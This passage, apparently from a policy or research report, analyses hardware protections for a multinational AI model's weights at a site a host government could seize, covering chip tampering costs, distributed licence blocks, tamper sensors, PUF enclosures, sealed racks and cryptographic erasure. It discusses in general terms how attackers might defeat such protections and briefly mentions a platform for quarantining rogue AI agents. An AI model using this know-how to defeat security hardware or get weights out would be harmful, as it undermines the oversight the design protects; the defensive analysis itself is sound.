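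Reading and editing the die require the most specialised equipment. A scanning electron microscope can image the circuits, and a focused ion beam can add or remove material to change them. O'Gara and colleagues report that both tools are getting cheaper. Chipmakers need similar methods to find out why their chips fail, so the tools and skilled operators are unlikely to become scarce. But the features on chips are getting smaller, and more layers of wiring cover them. Petrie notes that most common ion-beam tools cannot resolve the features of chips made on processes below about 7 nanometres. This should delay an ordinary laboratory for longer than a government with its own chip industry.

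Designers can also make tampering harder by embedding components in materials that are difficult to work with. O'Gara and colleagues suggest this mainly as a way to stop attackers from repeating a successful method on an industrial scale. But most existing work on tamper protection concerns smart cards and small controllers, and they report that nobody has tested it extensively on chips like those used to train AI. Without such tests, any estimate of how many days it would take to tamper with each accelerator is a guess.

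### A secret that opens every chip

The 1,008-day estimate holds only if the host has to do the same work on every chip. If the host instead spends 300 days finding a secret that unlocks all of them, and then needs ten minutes to apply it to each, the 20 workstations would finish the site in another three and a half days. If it did that research before the seizure, the partners would get only three and a half days of delay.

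Chuang and colleagues found a real system with this weakness. Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, ran confidential programs on many machines that all held the same master key. By extracting a private key from one machine, the researchers obtained the master key and with it the whole network's confidential data, regardless of how the other machines were physically protected.

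Giving each chip its own secret prevents this, but only if extracting each secret takes substantial effort. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that recovers the root secret behind a processor's attestation key using software alone. Anyone who has worked out such an attack can repeat it on other processors of the same type without a microscope or an ion beam. The relevant measure is therefore the effort needed for each chip after the first, which may be tiny even if the first took years. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* similarly concludes that giving each device a different version of a model limits how well one attack transfers to other devices, but does not help if the devices share credentials or software flaws.

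Even perfect separation between chips does little to protect the shared model, because the example site has room for 1,680 identical copies of the weights. Unique keys can stop someone from using one opened chip to unlock others, but a host that has read one complete copy already has all the weights.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

An attacker normally needs to succeed only once, but Petrie tries to make the attacker repeat the work thousands of times on each chip by spreading thousands of independent security blocks across an accelerator. Each block controls a small but necessary part of the chip, such as an addition circuit or a switch that routes data, and lets it run only while the block has a valid licence from whoever authorises the chip's use. Every block loses its licence when the chip loses power.

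Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, and the circuit that checks the licence's signature takes up most of the space. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of it. A block stores only the public half of a signing key, which can check licences but cannot create them, so reading the die does not reveal a secret that would unlock other chips.

Petrie expects an attacker to have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. To make that harder, the design puts the security transistors right next to the working ones, where a slip is likely to ruin both. If the attacker has to edit *m* blocks, and each edit succeeds without damage with probability *p*, the chance of ending up with a usable chip is

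*p^m*

For a chip with 10,000 blocks, a bare majority is 5,001.

| Reliability of each edit | Chance that a chip survives 5,001 edits | Usable chips from the 10,080 at the site |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.7% | About 68 |
| 99.99% | 61% | About 6,110 |
| 99.999% | 95% | About 9,590 |

An attacker who ruined one edit in a thousand would get almost no usable chips from the site, but could keep most of them by ruining only one in a hundred thousand. Even then, at ten minutes per edit, each chip would take about 35 days, and 20 workstations would need 48 years to finish the whole site.

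These calculations assume that defeating one block does not help an attacker defeat the next. A flaw in the circuit that all the blocks share would break this assumption, because an attacker could use the same trick on all 10,000 at once. A way of running the chip that avoids the blocks could also invalidate the calculations, so Petrie wants auditors to check that several blocks control each route for data and computation.

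Petrie proposes mixing several designs on the same chip so that a flaw in one is less likely to affect them all. Some blocks could use different cryptographic algorithms, including ones meant to resist quantum computers. Others could do without a random number generator, which is hard to verify, and a few could use no cryptography at all. A block without cryptography would store 10,000 secret bits in antifuses, tiny elements that a high voltage can switch permanently. Each licence would have to include 50 of those bits. After five years of monthly licences, an eavesdropper might know half of the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits to forge a licence. With a one-second wait between guesses, that would take around a year, so the design can delay forgery considerably but not prevent it.

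An attacker could also unlock every chip with a secret held outside them, the private key that signs the licences. Petrie proposes dividing this key among several parties, as the five governments do with the key to their model, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

The design is mainly meant to stop a secret project outside government, with about $1 billion and considerable expertise, from unlocking chips at scale unnoticed. Petrie treats a state that openly attacks chips it holds as a more ambitious case. Such a state may have helped to design or manufacture the chips, or may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. To catch changes made in the factory, Petrie suggests auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. Against either adversary, the aim is to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, a threshold that the example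 site only just reaches. The blocks do not hide the contents of the accelerator's memory, so they would not stop the host from reading the weights out of six chips.

Ansari considers redundancy the strength of Petrie's design and physical exposure its weakness, because the blocks are spread across the chip with no single protected boundary around them. The main alternative is one supervising processor in its own enclosure. Ansari considers that easier to harden, but it gives the attacker a single target. Exposure seems the lesser worry as long as an attacker has to make a separate, delicate edit to each block. A flaw shared by the blocks would do more damage, and no enclosure would correct it. The two approaches can be combined, and Petrie lists enclosures among the possible additions.

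Nobody has yet built an accelerator with these blocks, so it is unknown how reliably an edit would work or how long it would take. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of extra circuits could complicate the chip's layout, and that a fault in them could block legitimate use. Trying to defeat even a few blocks on a test chip would be a better test of the design's strength than counting the blocks.

### What chipmakers offer

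A non-profit task force that includes engineers from leading AI companies published the first draft of the SL5 standard in March 2026. The standard aims to enable AI companies to withstand attacks by the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The draft warns that the threat models of current commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks, which is slightly too broad for NVIDIA. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, which the draft cites, covers "basic physical attacks" such as tapping a connection and excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". The distinction matters little if the host is prepared to open the package.

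The draft standard goes much further, calling for tamper protection wherever confidential data is unencrypted. Because an accelerator has to work on unencrypted data, this includes its computing cores and memory as well as the root of trust. Each organisation chooses the mechanism based on its own risk assessment. The draft also recommends that AI companies involve chipmakers before an accelerator's architecture is settled, because such features take years to develop and nobody can add them afterwards. It leaves open whether suitable accelerators will exist in time.

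Even an accelerator that met the standard might not be enough for the five governments. The standard assumes that the organisation running the site also defends it, with guards, vetted staff and controlled entrances to slow an intruder. At the example site the host controls all of these, so the hardware alone would have to provide the delay.

The closest thing to a product with strong physical protection is AMD's Versal TR line of much smaller chips, announced on 12 November 2026. They combine ordinary processor cores, AI circuits and logic that customers can reconfigure. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* reports that AMD bonds a second die full of sensors to the main one, covering its entire back. Attackers often go in through the back because no wiring covers the transistors there. If someone removes or tampers with the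 sensing die, the chip will not start. Separate detectors look for voltage disturbances, including ones that hit two supply lines at once.

AMD describes its tamper-resistant Versal chips as the first devices of their type with built-in protection for the back of the chip. Sugue (2026), in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*, lists the intended markets as defence, critical infrastructure, financial technology and data-centre networking. AMD expects to have samples in the second half of 2027 and to begin production in the first half of 2028. Its announcement gives no test results. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* recommends that makers who claim this sort of protection state which physical attacks they tested, which the design mitigates and which are out of scope, and a buyer would want that list before relying on the chip.

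Versal TR is too slow to replace a data-centre accelerator. The fastest version performs up to 369 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers. VentureBeat reports 20,000 trillion per second for each accelerator in NVIDIA's GB300 rack and 50,000 trillion for the newer Rubin generation. Those figures are for four-bit numbers, which are easier to process. Compared directly, the NVIDIA chips are about 54 and 136 times as fast. If eight-bit work runs at half the speed of four-bit work, a common rule of thumb, the ratios fall to about 27 and 68. Replacing the example site's accelerators would therefore take hundreds of thousands of Versal TR devices.

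Such a chip could more plausibly guard an accelerator, for example as the supervising processor that checks whether the partners have approved a task. That would protect the rules and keys in the supervising chip, but not the weights, which would remain in the accelerator. Versal TR might also be useful for experiments, since it is a reconfigurable chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that researchers who cannot get help from AI chip designers start by testing tamper protection on chips of this kind.

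As of early December 2026, no maker of data-centre accelerators appears to have announced anything comparable. NVIDIA's recent security work addresses other threats. According to VentureBeat, its Vera Rubin rack encrypts every connection between its processors, which should hinder eavesdropping between chips but does not stop someone from opening one. *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (Uko, 2026) describes a security platform, launched in October, that can quarantine misbehaving AI agents within milliseconds. The platform is meant to contain software and offers no obvious defence against a government examining the chips under a microscope.

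AMD's method would also be hard to apply directly to a large accelerator, because Versal TR's sensors are on the back of the die, where an accelerator's cooling system has to remove up to 1,200 watts of heat.

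## Sensing a break-in around a hot accelerator

Banks and governments keep some of their most valuable keys in cryptographic coprocessors, small computers that erase their secrets when someone breaks in. Many are expansion cards, and a standard slot supplies at most 75 watts, so a maker can surround the electronics with sensors without overheating them. An accelerator gives off up to 16 times as much heat. It also needs repairs often enough that having to open a sealed box each time would be inconvenient.

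### Cryptographic coprocessors and their ratings

The usual yardstick for these devices is FIPS 140, a US government standard with four levels. A laboratory tests each module, and NIST reviews the results before it issues a certificate. Two guides from security companies, SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* and Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, describe how the requirements rise from level to level. The physical ones are roughly these:

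| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Signs of tampering, such as broken seals |
| 3 | Secrets that are hard to reach, and erasure if the module detects tampering |
| 4 | Active sensing of intrusion with immediate erasure, and protection against extreme temperatures and voltages |

Level 4 is for places where nobody can guarantee physical security, such as the host's building. The temperature and voltage requirement matters because extreme cold or an unusual supply voltage can make electronics malfunction before anyone touches the enclosure.

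Level 4 means a module passed a laboratory's tests, but a host government could buy dozens of the same module and practise on them for years. No certificate can therefore support Utimaco's advertised claim that its own module "makes physical security irrelevant". Petrie and Aarne think states can probably get through the best enclosures now on sale, but find the cost per device hard to estimate. Outsiders cannot narrow that estimate much because makers publish little about how their enclosures work.

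The public record is fairly good. Cryptsoft's copy of an early certificate shows that in November 2000 IBM's 4758 coprocessor was rated Level 4 for physical security but only Level 3 overall. The standard grades several areas separately, so a buyer has to check the physical security rating. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of the current top-rated devices, but they noted a break of an older IBM coprocessor. A break also need not involve the enclosure, because a module whose software accepts a command it should reject can release a key while every sensor reads normal.

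Products that hold Level 4 today are hard to name. Petrie and Aarne counted four in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. But under NIST's transition rules, every certificate issued under FIPS 140-2, the older version of the standard, moved to a historical list after 21 September 2026. That includes the certificate for IBM's 4770-001 card, whose Level 4 rating has that expiry date in NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023). Two earlier IBM cards with Level 4 ratings, the 4767 and the 4769, are also on the historical list, according to NIST's *Certificate #3164* and *Certificate #4079*.

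The replacements were still being validated under the newer FIPS 140-3 on 30 November 2026, when NIST's *Modules In Process List* included two IBM 4770-001 modules and Utimaco's u.trust Anchor CSe. The list doesn't give security levels, but Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* describes the CSe series as designed for Level 4. Private Machines' ENFORCER R2 was on the list in September, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), but was not among the modules shown in November. It may have passed or been withdrawn, or it may be one of nine modules that the November list does not display.

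The move to historical status on 22 September did not weaken the older cards, and IBM's remained as hard to open as before. AMP Inc.'s *FIPS 140-2 Expiration* explains that historical status differs from revocation and that US agencies may keep using modules with that status in existing systems.

The September list also included a cryptographic module for NVIDIA's Vera, the host processor in its newest racks, again with no level given. Even a high rating would cover only that module, since a certificate applies only within a defined boundary. The model's weights would be outside that boundary, in the accelerators' memory.

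### Conductive meshes and other sensors

A conductive mesh is a common way to sense a hole in an enclosure. It is a fine track that winds back and forth across the whole surface. The simplest circuit measures the track's resistance, which rises if the track is cut and falls if two parts of it short together. But a tool thinner than the gap between two lines may pass through without touching either.

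Measuring capacitance can narrow this gap. Capacitance is the amount of charge that two conductors hold at a given voltage, and it depends on the distance between them and the material around them. A drill that removes some of that material can change the reading even if it misses both conductors. Temperature also changes the reading, so a more sensitive mesh can also raise more false alarms.

A mesh of either kind covers only the surface it wraps. It cannot sense a disturbance that arrives through the power cable, and radiation can pass through it without damaging it. Petrie and Aarne therefore list further sensors for radiation, voltage, lasers, temperature and the rate at which temperature changes. Each covers a different kind of attack and leaves others to its neighbours:

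| Sensor | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lid switch | Whether a cover is closed | A hole anywhere else |
| Resistance mesh | Cuts and short circuits in the track | Holes between the lines |
| Capacitance mesh | Changes in and around the conductors | Changes no larger than those that temperature causes |
| Light sensor | Light entering a dark enclosure, including some lasers | Work in darkness, or at wavelengths it cannot detect |
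| Temperature sensor | Unusual heat or cold, or a sudden change | Interference at normal temperatures |
| Voltage sensor | Disturbances in the power supply | Disturbances too short or too local to register |
| Radiation sensor | X-rays and similar radiation | Mechanical or electrical intrusion |
| Radio | Changes in how waves travel inside a case | Objects that barely affect the waves |

Tampering is harder to detect with temperature and voltage sensors in an accelerator than in a coprocessor. An accelerator heats up quickly and draws far more current when it goes from idle to full load, which may happen many times a day. Narrow sensor limits would cause false alarms during ordinary work, but limits wide enough to prevent them would let an attacker disturb the chip without setting off the sensors. Comparing each reading with the chip's current workload could ease this problem, because a sudden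 drop in temperature would then count as suspicious only if the workload didn't explain it.

Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading many sensors around the enclosure, each able to trigger the response by itself, so that an attacker cannot prevent the response by disabling one of them. However, a single faulty sensor can then trigger it too. A designer could require two sensors to agree, which would remove many false alarms, but an attacker could then set off one sensor without triggering the response.

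### Radio measurements inside a metal case

A mesh has to wrap whatever it protects, which is awkward for something as large as a server. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) instead proposes using radio waves to sense the whole interior of a metal case. Antennas inside the case send and receive the waves, which reflect off the walls, boards and cables, so the received signal depends on everything in the case. The system keeps measuring this signal and raises an alarm when it changes too much. Pushing a tool into the case should change it enough to trigger the alarm.

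*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) reports that the method protected a complete server of the standard 19-inch rack width under real-world conditions. That is a much larger volume than the single chips and small modules that most tamper sensors cover. But Petrie and Aarne point out that the tests used only metallic probes. Metal reflects radio waves strongly, so it is probably among the easier materials to detect. Glass, plastic or ceramic tools might disturb the signal much less, so a designer would want tests with them before relying on radio alone.

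False alarms are the other problem, because things inside a server move even when nobody is tampering. The 2025 paper singles out the server's fans. It also notes that the waves have to reach every part of the enclosure, since a tool may go unnoticed where the signal is weak. To address both problems, the researchers added a reconfigurable intelligent surface, a panel whose reflections a computer can change. They used it to tune the radio environment inside the case, which made detection more sensitive and more robust.

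A rack at the example site would be bigger and more crowded than one server. Liquid cooling would remove many of the fans but add pumps and moving fluid, and water absorbs radio waves. The server results would therefore be weak evidence about the rack until somebody repeated the tests in a working one.

The system also needs a very low false-alarm rate because it measures so often. Suppose each rack takes ten radio measurements a second, or about 315 million a year, and each measurement has a one-in-a-billion chance of raising a false alarm. A rack would then raise about one false alarm every three years, and 140 racks would raise about 44 a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers.

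### Enclosures that double as a key

Active sensors need a battery in case the host cuts the power, but an enclosure doesn't need one if the key is derived from the enclosure itself. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or structure with manufacturing irregularities that a device measures to produce a key. Chips often use irregularities in their own memory cells, while a PUF enclosure uses the capacitances of its mesh, which are never exactly the same in any two meshes.

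Immler and colleagues described an envelope of this kind in 2018, and *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) uses it as a reference design. The envelope has two layers of electrodes and two shielding layers, and the device inside measures the capacitance between the electrodes of one layer and those of the other. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains how such measurements protect a device's secrets. Each time the device starts, it does roughly this:

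1. It measures the capacitances of the mesh.
2. An error-correcting code removes small differences caused by noise, temperature and other changes in the surroundings.
3. The device turns the result into a key, which it uses to decrypt its other keys.

If someone has drilled through the envelope, the capacitances differ by more than the code can correct. The device then gets the wrong key, or none, and its stored secrets stay encrypted. This works even if the device was off during the attack and no sensor was running.

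The second step is delicate because the code has to correct the bit flips caused by a hot day but not those caused by a small hole, which the 2022 paper calls a "dilemma". Suppose the mesh yields 1,000 bits, normal temperature changes flip up to 40 of them, and the code can correct 50. A hole that flips 60 bits always destroys the key, but one that flips 8 never does, because the total is only 48 even on the hottest normal day. If the designer lowers the limit to 41, the device will detect the smaller hole on a hot day but may still miss it on a mild one, and an unusually hot day could destroy the key with nobody near the machine. Better codes help, but they can't distinguish a hole from a temperature change when both have the same effect on the measurements.

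A PUF enclosure combines tamper evidence and tamper response. The damage itself makes the device's key unrecoverable, so the holder can't prevent the loss by blocking a message or cutting the power. Without the key, the device can't sign an attestation report, which lets its partners detect remotely that something is wrong. The attacker also can't get the secrets stored in the device.

The protection is much weaker while the machine is running. By then the device has derived its key and decrypted its secrets, and a hole in the envelope does not remove them from memory. The device would have to measure the mesh again to find the damage. If that takes three seconds, a tool advancing at 10 millimetres a second travels 3 centimetres, more than the distance from an accelerator's lid to its die. Designs like that of Immler and colleagues therefore include faster sensing that runs while the device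 is on.

| | Active sensing | PUF enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a break-in while running | Close to a millisecond | Possibly seconds |
| Protection while switched off | Only as long as the battery lasts | Yes, without a battery |
| What an intrusion does | Sets off a response, such as erasure | Makes the key unrecoverable |
| Typical false alarm | A sensor reading outside its limits | A key lost to unusual conditions |

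Petrie and Aarne raise two further problems with PUFs. First, when the device derives its key, the secret must travel along wires and sit in registers, where an attacker with fine probes might read it. They suggest placing these circuits where nobody can reach them without first destroying the PUF. Second, losing a key stops an accelerator from working only if the key protects something the chip needs, such as its firmware. An attacker who gets an unencrypted copy of that firmware, perhaps from one disloyal employee of the manufacturer, could use it to make every chip work again. A PUF is therefore better at protecting secrets unique to each device than at denying the host computing capacity.

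At the example site, a PUF enclosure would suit the devices' identity keys, which have to survive shipping, storage and power cuts. The weights are in memory only while the machines are running, so they need active sensing, which requires a battery.

The battery's size depends heavily on the sensor. A small cell might hold 3 watt-hours. A mesh circuit that averages 100 microwatts could run on it for more than three years, while a radio system that needs one watt would drain it in three hours. A host that has cut the mains could wait for the battery to run out, so a device has to treat a nearly empty battery as an attack and erase its secrets while it still has power. That makes long storage risky for honest owners. According to the 2025 paper, easier handling is among the main advantages of a PUF, since the owner can switch the device off completely.

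### Getting 1,200 watts through the boundary

An enclosure around an accelerator can run between the chip and its cooling plate, or it can contain both. Petrie and Aarne say that a layer between them would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. Suppose the mesh is on a plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick, and 1,200 watts pass through it from 16 square centimetres of silicon. By a rough calculation, the chip would have to be about 375 °C hotter than the plate, which would destroy it. A layer of metal or ceramic that conducts heat a thousand times better would add less than half a degree. A chip-level enclosure would therefore need a mesh made with a different material from the flexible films that carry many printed circuits.

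If the boundary also encloses the cooling plate, air or liquid has to cross the boundary. Removing 1,200 watts of heat with air that warms by 15 °C takes about 66 litres of air a second. For the 72 accelerators in a rack, that is nearly 5 cubic metres a second. An opening that lets in this much air can also let in a tool. Petrie and Aarne suggest blocking the opening with metal-coated foam. Air could pass through the foam, but there would be no straight path through it, and radio sensors would detect a change in its shape.

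Liquid cooling is easier to guard than air cooling because liquid carries much more heat for its volume. A rack's accelerators need only about two litres of water a second if the water warms by 10 °C, so the openings can be a few pipes instead of a wall of vents. The coolant could flow through a protective layer like the foam, placed inside the pipes. Alternatively, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger at the boundary, so that no fluid crosses the boundary. However, the exchanger's thin metal walls would become part of the enclosure and would be hard to cover with a mesh. The pump would also be sealed inside, where nobody could repair it.

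The host still controls the water on the other side and can chill it, warm it or shut it off. From inside, a deliberate shut-off looks much the same as a pump failure. A sensible design would power down the accelerators when cooling stops and keep the sensors running on their battery. The temperature limits for detecting an attack could then be set well outside the range an ordinary cooling fault produces.

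### Failed accelerators in a sealed rack

For security, Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open an enclosure after its makers have closed it. Accelerators fail too often for this to be painless. Suppose 5% of the accelerators still working fail permanently each year. After four years, a sealed rack of 72 will have lost

*72 × (1 − 0.95⁴) ≈ 13*

and 59 will remain. The first failure will come after about 100 days on average. Some racks will be unlucky, but about 19 in 20 should have at least 53 working accelerators left.

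The 5% is an assumption. The interruptions in Meta's large training run work out to at most about 15 hardware faults a year for every 100 accelerators, which gives a rough ceiling. A restart fixes many of these faults, and others are in cables, switches or host processors, so the rate of permanent accelerator failures should be well below 15%. The sealed rack would lose about 3 accelerators in four years at 1% a year, and about 25 at 10%. Anyone planning a sealed rack would want to see the operator's replacement records before choosing a rate.

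The 13 accelerators would fail at different times over the four years, so on average the rack would be missing about 10% of its accelerators. That raises the cost of the remaining computing by about 11%. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an extra cost of 1 or 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong top-level support. By that standard, a sealed rack is too expensive for routine use but might be acceptable for a model that five governments share.

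The rack also has to keep working when some of its accelerators are dead. Solid-state drives handle a similar problem with spare memory to replace worn-out regions. Petrie and Aarne expect working around dead accelerators to be easier with the NVL72's central switches than in the grids that link Google's AI chips, where one dead chip interferes with the routes between others. Spare accelerators do not help if a switch, power supply or pump fails.

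The alternative is to open the rack. If technicians opened one after every failure, the site would have about 500 openings a year, each a chance to tamper. One scheduled opening per rack per year would reduce that to 140. On average, about 2.5% of the accelerators would be out of service, a small loss for cutting the openings by almost three-quarters. The partners could insist that a rack erase its secrets before it opens and that their own inspectors watch the repair and reseal the rack.

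### Choosing where to draw the boundary

Petrie and Aarne consider boundaries of every size, from one chip to a whole data centre. At the example site the choice changes how many enclosures the partners have to maintain, how many the host must breach at once to hold a full copy of the weights, and how likely an enclosure is to get through four years without a failure inside it:

| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Enclosures at the site | Breaches for one copy | Chance of no failed accelerator in four years |
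|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 10,080 | 6 | 81% |
| Board with one accelerator | 1 | 10,080 | 6 | 81% |
| Tray | 4 | 2,520 | 2 | 44% |
| Rack | 72 | 140 | 1 | About 1 in 2.6 million |
| Building | 10,080 | 1 | 1 | Practically zero |

Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they depend less on the details of the accelerator. One that fits a standard tray or rack could hold equipment from several makers, and nobody would have to wait years for a new chip. But its larger surface has more room for flaws, and a single breach exposes everything inside.

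A boundary at the chip is the hardest to get through. An attacker would probably need a tool such as a focused ion beam, and the chipmaker could add the protection before anyone could tamper with the chip in transit. Repairs are also simple, because technicians can replace a dead accelerator without opening its enclosure. At a 5% failure rate, the site would replace about 500 accelerators a year. Sealed trays are more wasteful. If the partners replaced every tray at its first failure, they would remove about 470 trays in the first year, along with nearly 1,400 accelerators that still worked.

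The boundary also determines how much traffic must be encrypted, since anything that leaves the enclosure crosses space the host controls. For the H100, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between accelerators would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power. If the boundary excludes the accelerator's own memory, encrypting traffic to and from that memory would take about 11%. A rack enclosure keeps both kinds of traffic inside, so only the slower connections to other racks and to storage need encryption. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits could reduce the overhead.

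Sealing the building instead would solve the repair problem, because technicians could work inside as usual. But the technicians work for the host, and an enclosure protects little if the adversary has to be inside it every day. Sealing the building would make sense only if the partners' own guards and engineers ran it, and a host willing to expel them could still take it by force.

Small enclosures give the host more chances to steal the weights. Suppose every enclosure detects 99% of break-ins in time. If the host attacks all 140 racks, it has about a 76% chance of getting into at least one, which is enough to copy the weights. If it attacks 10,080 individually sealed chips, it should get into about 100, and it needs only six for a copy. A 99% detection rate would leave the host with only 1% of the site's computing capacity, but a chip enclosure has to be much more reliable than that to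 protect the weights.

Petrie and Aarne suggest placing a smaller enclosure inside a larger one, which keeps tools away from it. For the example site, the most promising arrangement may be a rack enclosure that the partners open once a year, containing accelerator packages whose own boundary never opens. An attacker would have to defeat the rack's sensors before attacking a chip, and every accelerator would stay sealed while a technician made a repair inside the rack. Manufacturers could probably develop the rack enclosure first, because the inner boundary needs a sensing layer that can carry 1,200 watts of heat, which requires the chipmaker's help.

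## Erasing keys and model weights

If the sensors around a rack at the example site detect a break-in while the machines are running, the least drastic automatic response is to erase the secrets inside the rack. The shared model's weights are encrypted on the storage drives, so erasing the key makes them unreadable. The accelerators' memory also holds an unencrypted copy for use, and the rack has to erase the weights themselves there.

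### From the root of trust to the encrypted weights

A device usually protects stored data with a chain of keys, each of which helps to unlock the next. For the shared model, the chain might look like this:

1. The root of trust reads a secret number from its fuses and derives a device key from it.
2. The device key unlocks the storage key, but only in combination with a key that any three of the five governments can assemble.
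3. The storage key decrypts the weights.

Cryptographic erasure destroys the storage key, which has much the same effect as destroying the encrypted weights. There are about 10^77 possible keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. Destroying the key also takes far less time, because it is 256 bits long and the weights are about 8 trillion bits. Destroying the device key works just as well, because nothing else can unlock the storage key.

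The L.O.C.K. specification from the Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, sets out a chain of this kind for storage drives (OCP, 2025). The drive contributes two keys. It keeps one in rewritable flash memory and derives the other partly from a random number in its fuses. The drive's ordinary software cannot use that number to rebuild the key. Data on the drive is readable only while both keys exist.

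Fuses can change only once, so the drive erases the random number by blowing every fuse that stores it, which leaves no difference between the ones and the zeros. OCP considers it highly difficult to recover a secret after that, even for a state that takes a stolen drive apart. Each drive has 4 to 16 sets of fuses and uses one per erasure. If false alarms came once every three years, as in the radio example, four sets would last 12 years. Blowing the fuses also involves restarting the drive, so a fast response would have to erase the flash key first and blow the fuses later.

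Microsoft says it developed L.O.C.K. with Google and three makers of storage drives. OCP says the reason was that cloud companies don't trust the erasure features drives already have, so by default they still destroy their old drives. A designer should probably be equally wary of a drive if the only evidence that it can erase its key is the maker's promise.

The storage industry association SNIA (2025) describes drives that never store the key permanently. A server supplies the key when needed, and the drive loses it when the power goes off, so a host gains nothing by cutting the power.

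Drives can also require several parties' consent. In the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Storage Feature Set* (2026), each party registers an access key, and the drive needs all of these keys to unlock the storage key. The drive does not keep the access keys after a reset. If someone removes or changes a registration, the storage key becomes unrecoverable. If five governments each registered a key, each would have a veto. To keep their three-of-five rule, they could register a single access key, split so that any three of them could reconstruct it.

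### When a lost key really protects the data

The current US guidance on erasing storage media is Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025). NIST's July 2025 draft of the document distinguishes three degrees of erasure. Clearing protects against someone who reads the device through its normal interface. Purging defeats the best laboratory techniques but can leave the device reusable. Destroying also defeats those techniques and makes the device unusable.

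Cryptographic erasure can qualify as purging, and according to the draft it usually takes a fraction of a second. Overwriting a terabyte at 5 gigabytes a second would take more than three minutes and might miss spare areas of flash memory that ordinary commands cannot reach. Force is also unreliable because, as the draft notes, shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts of it readable in a laboratory.

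Cryptographic erasure works only under certain conditions:

| Condition | How it could fail at the example site |
|---|---|
| No usable copy of the key survives | A copy remains in a server's memory, the drive's key cache or a backup |
| The encryption is sound | The key was predictable, or someone later breaks the cipher |
| The weights were encrypted before they reached the drive | An engineer switched on encryption after loading them |
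| No decrypted copy remains | A crash report includes part of the memory, or the accelerators still hold the weights |

The strength of the encryption matters for longer than the hardware does, because the host can keep the terabyte of encrypted weights for decades in case someone finds a weakness in the cipher. By then, the model may have lost most of its value.

Erasing every copy of the key is difficult when five governments hold parts of it. The host has one part and needs only two more to reconstruct the key. If that key were enough to read the drives, two partners that sided with the host could undo the erasure. But reading a drive also requires its device key, so once the drive has erased that key, even all five governments together cannot read the drive.

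NIST's draft warns against relying on cryptographic erasure when backup copies of the key exist, unless the organisation is confident in how it manages them. According to NIST (2025), the final version clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. It also refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, for erasing the keys.

The partners would also like proof that an erasure has worked. A drive with L.O.C.K. can report whether it still has the keys. But in the accelerator design that Petrie and colleagues propose, the tamper response also wipes the private key the chip uses to sign its reports, so the chip cannot prove afterwards that the erasure worked. The partners would notice only that the chip had stopped reporting, which could equally mean that the host had cut a cable.

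NIST's guidance is mainly for organisations that are disposing of equipment and have time to check the erasure. It advises most of them to focus on storage that keeps its contents without power. At a seized site, the more urgent problem is memory that still has power.

### Clearing a running accelerator

Erasing the storage key does nothing to weights that an accelerator has already decrypted. If the accelerator can write to its memory at 8 terabytes a second, overwriting all 192 GB takes

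*192 GB / 8,000 GB per second = 0.024 seconds*

or 24 milliseconds. Every accelerator can overwrite its own memory at the same time, so the whole site needs no longer than a single chip. With another millisecond for a sensor to react, a tool advancing at 10 millimetres a second would travel only a quarter of a millimetre before the weights were gone. That is a peak speed, but even at half of it the tool would move less than half a millimetre.

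The accelerator can overwrite its memory in 24 milliseconds only if the memory controller, the circuit that reads and writes the memory, still works and has power. If the power fails after 10 milliseconds, the accelerator has overwritten 80 GB and 112 GB remain, so a designer would want an energy reserve inside the enclosure. Overwriting all 192 GB at the full 1,200 watts would take about 29 joules, less than 0.3% of the energy in the 3 watt-hour cell from the earlier battery example. Such a small cell could not supply 1,200 watts, but a capacitor charged during normal operation might.

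*PULSAR* (2023) reports a way to destroy data in ordinary memory chips significantly faster than earlier techniques, by changing many rows of cells at once. Its tests used standard memory modules, and the stacked memory in an accelerator might not allow the same operations. If the accelerator encrypts its memory, the tamper response could erase the encryption key instead of the memory's contents, but it would still have to clear any weights on the processor die.

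The order of erasure also matters. The keys are tiny, so the device can erase them first and lose almost no time. It could then overwrite the memory that contains weights, followed by the memory that contains requests in progress.

The response also needs to cover every place the weights might be. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would make this easier by keeping weights encrypted as they travel through the server and decrypting them only inside the accelerator. Past attacks suggest checking carefully that the accelerator's memory is cleared. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes several in which one program recovered another's data from a graphics chip that had cleared its memory incompletely or not at all. Manufacturers have since fixed many of these flaws.

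### Data that outlasts the power

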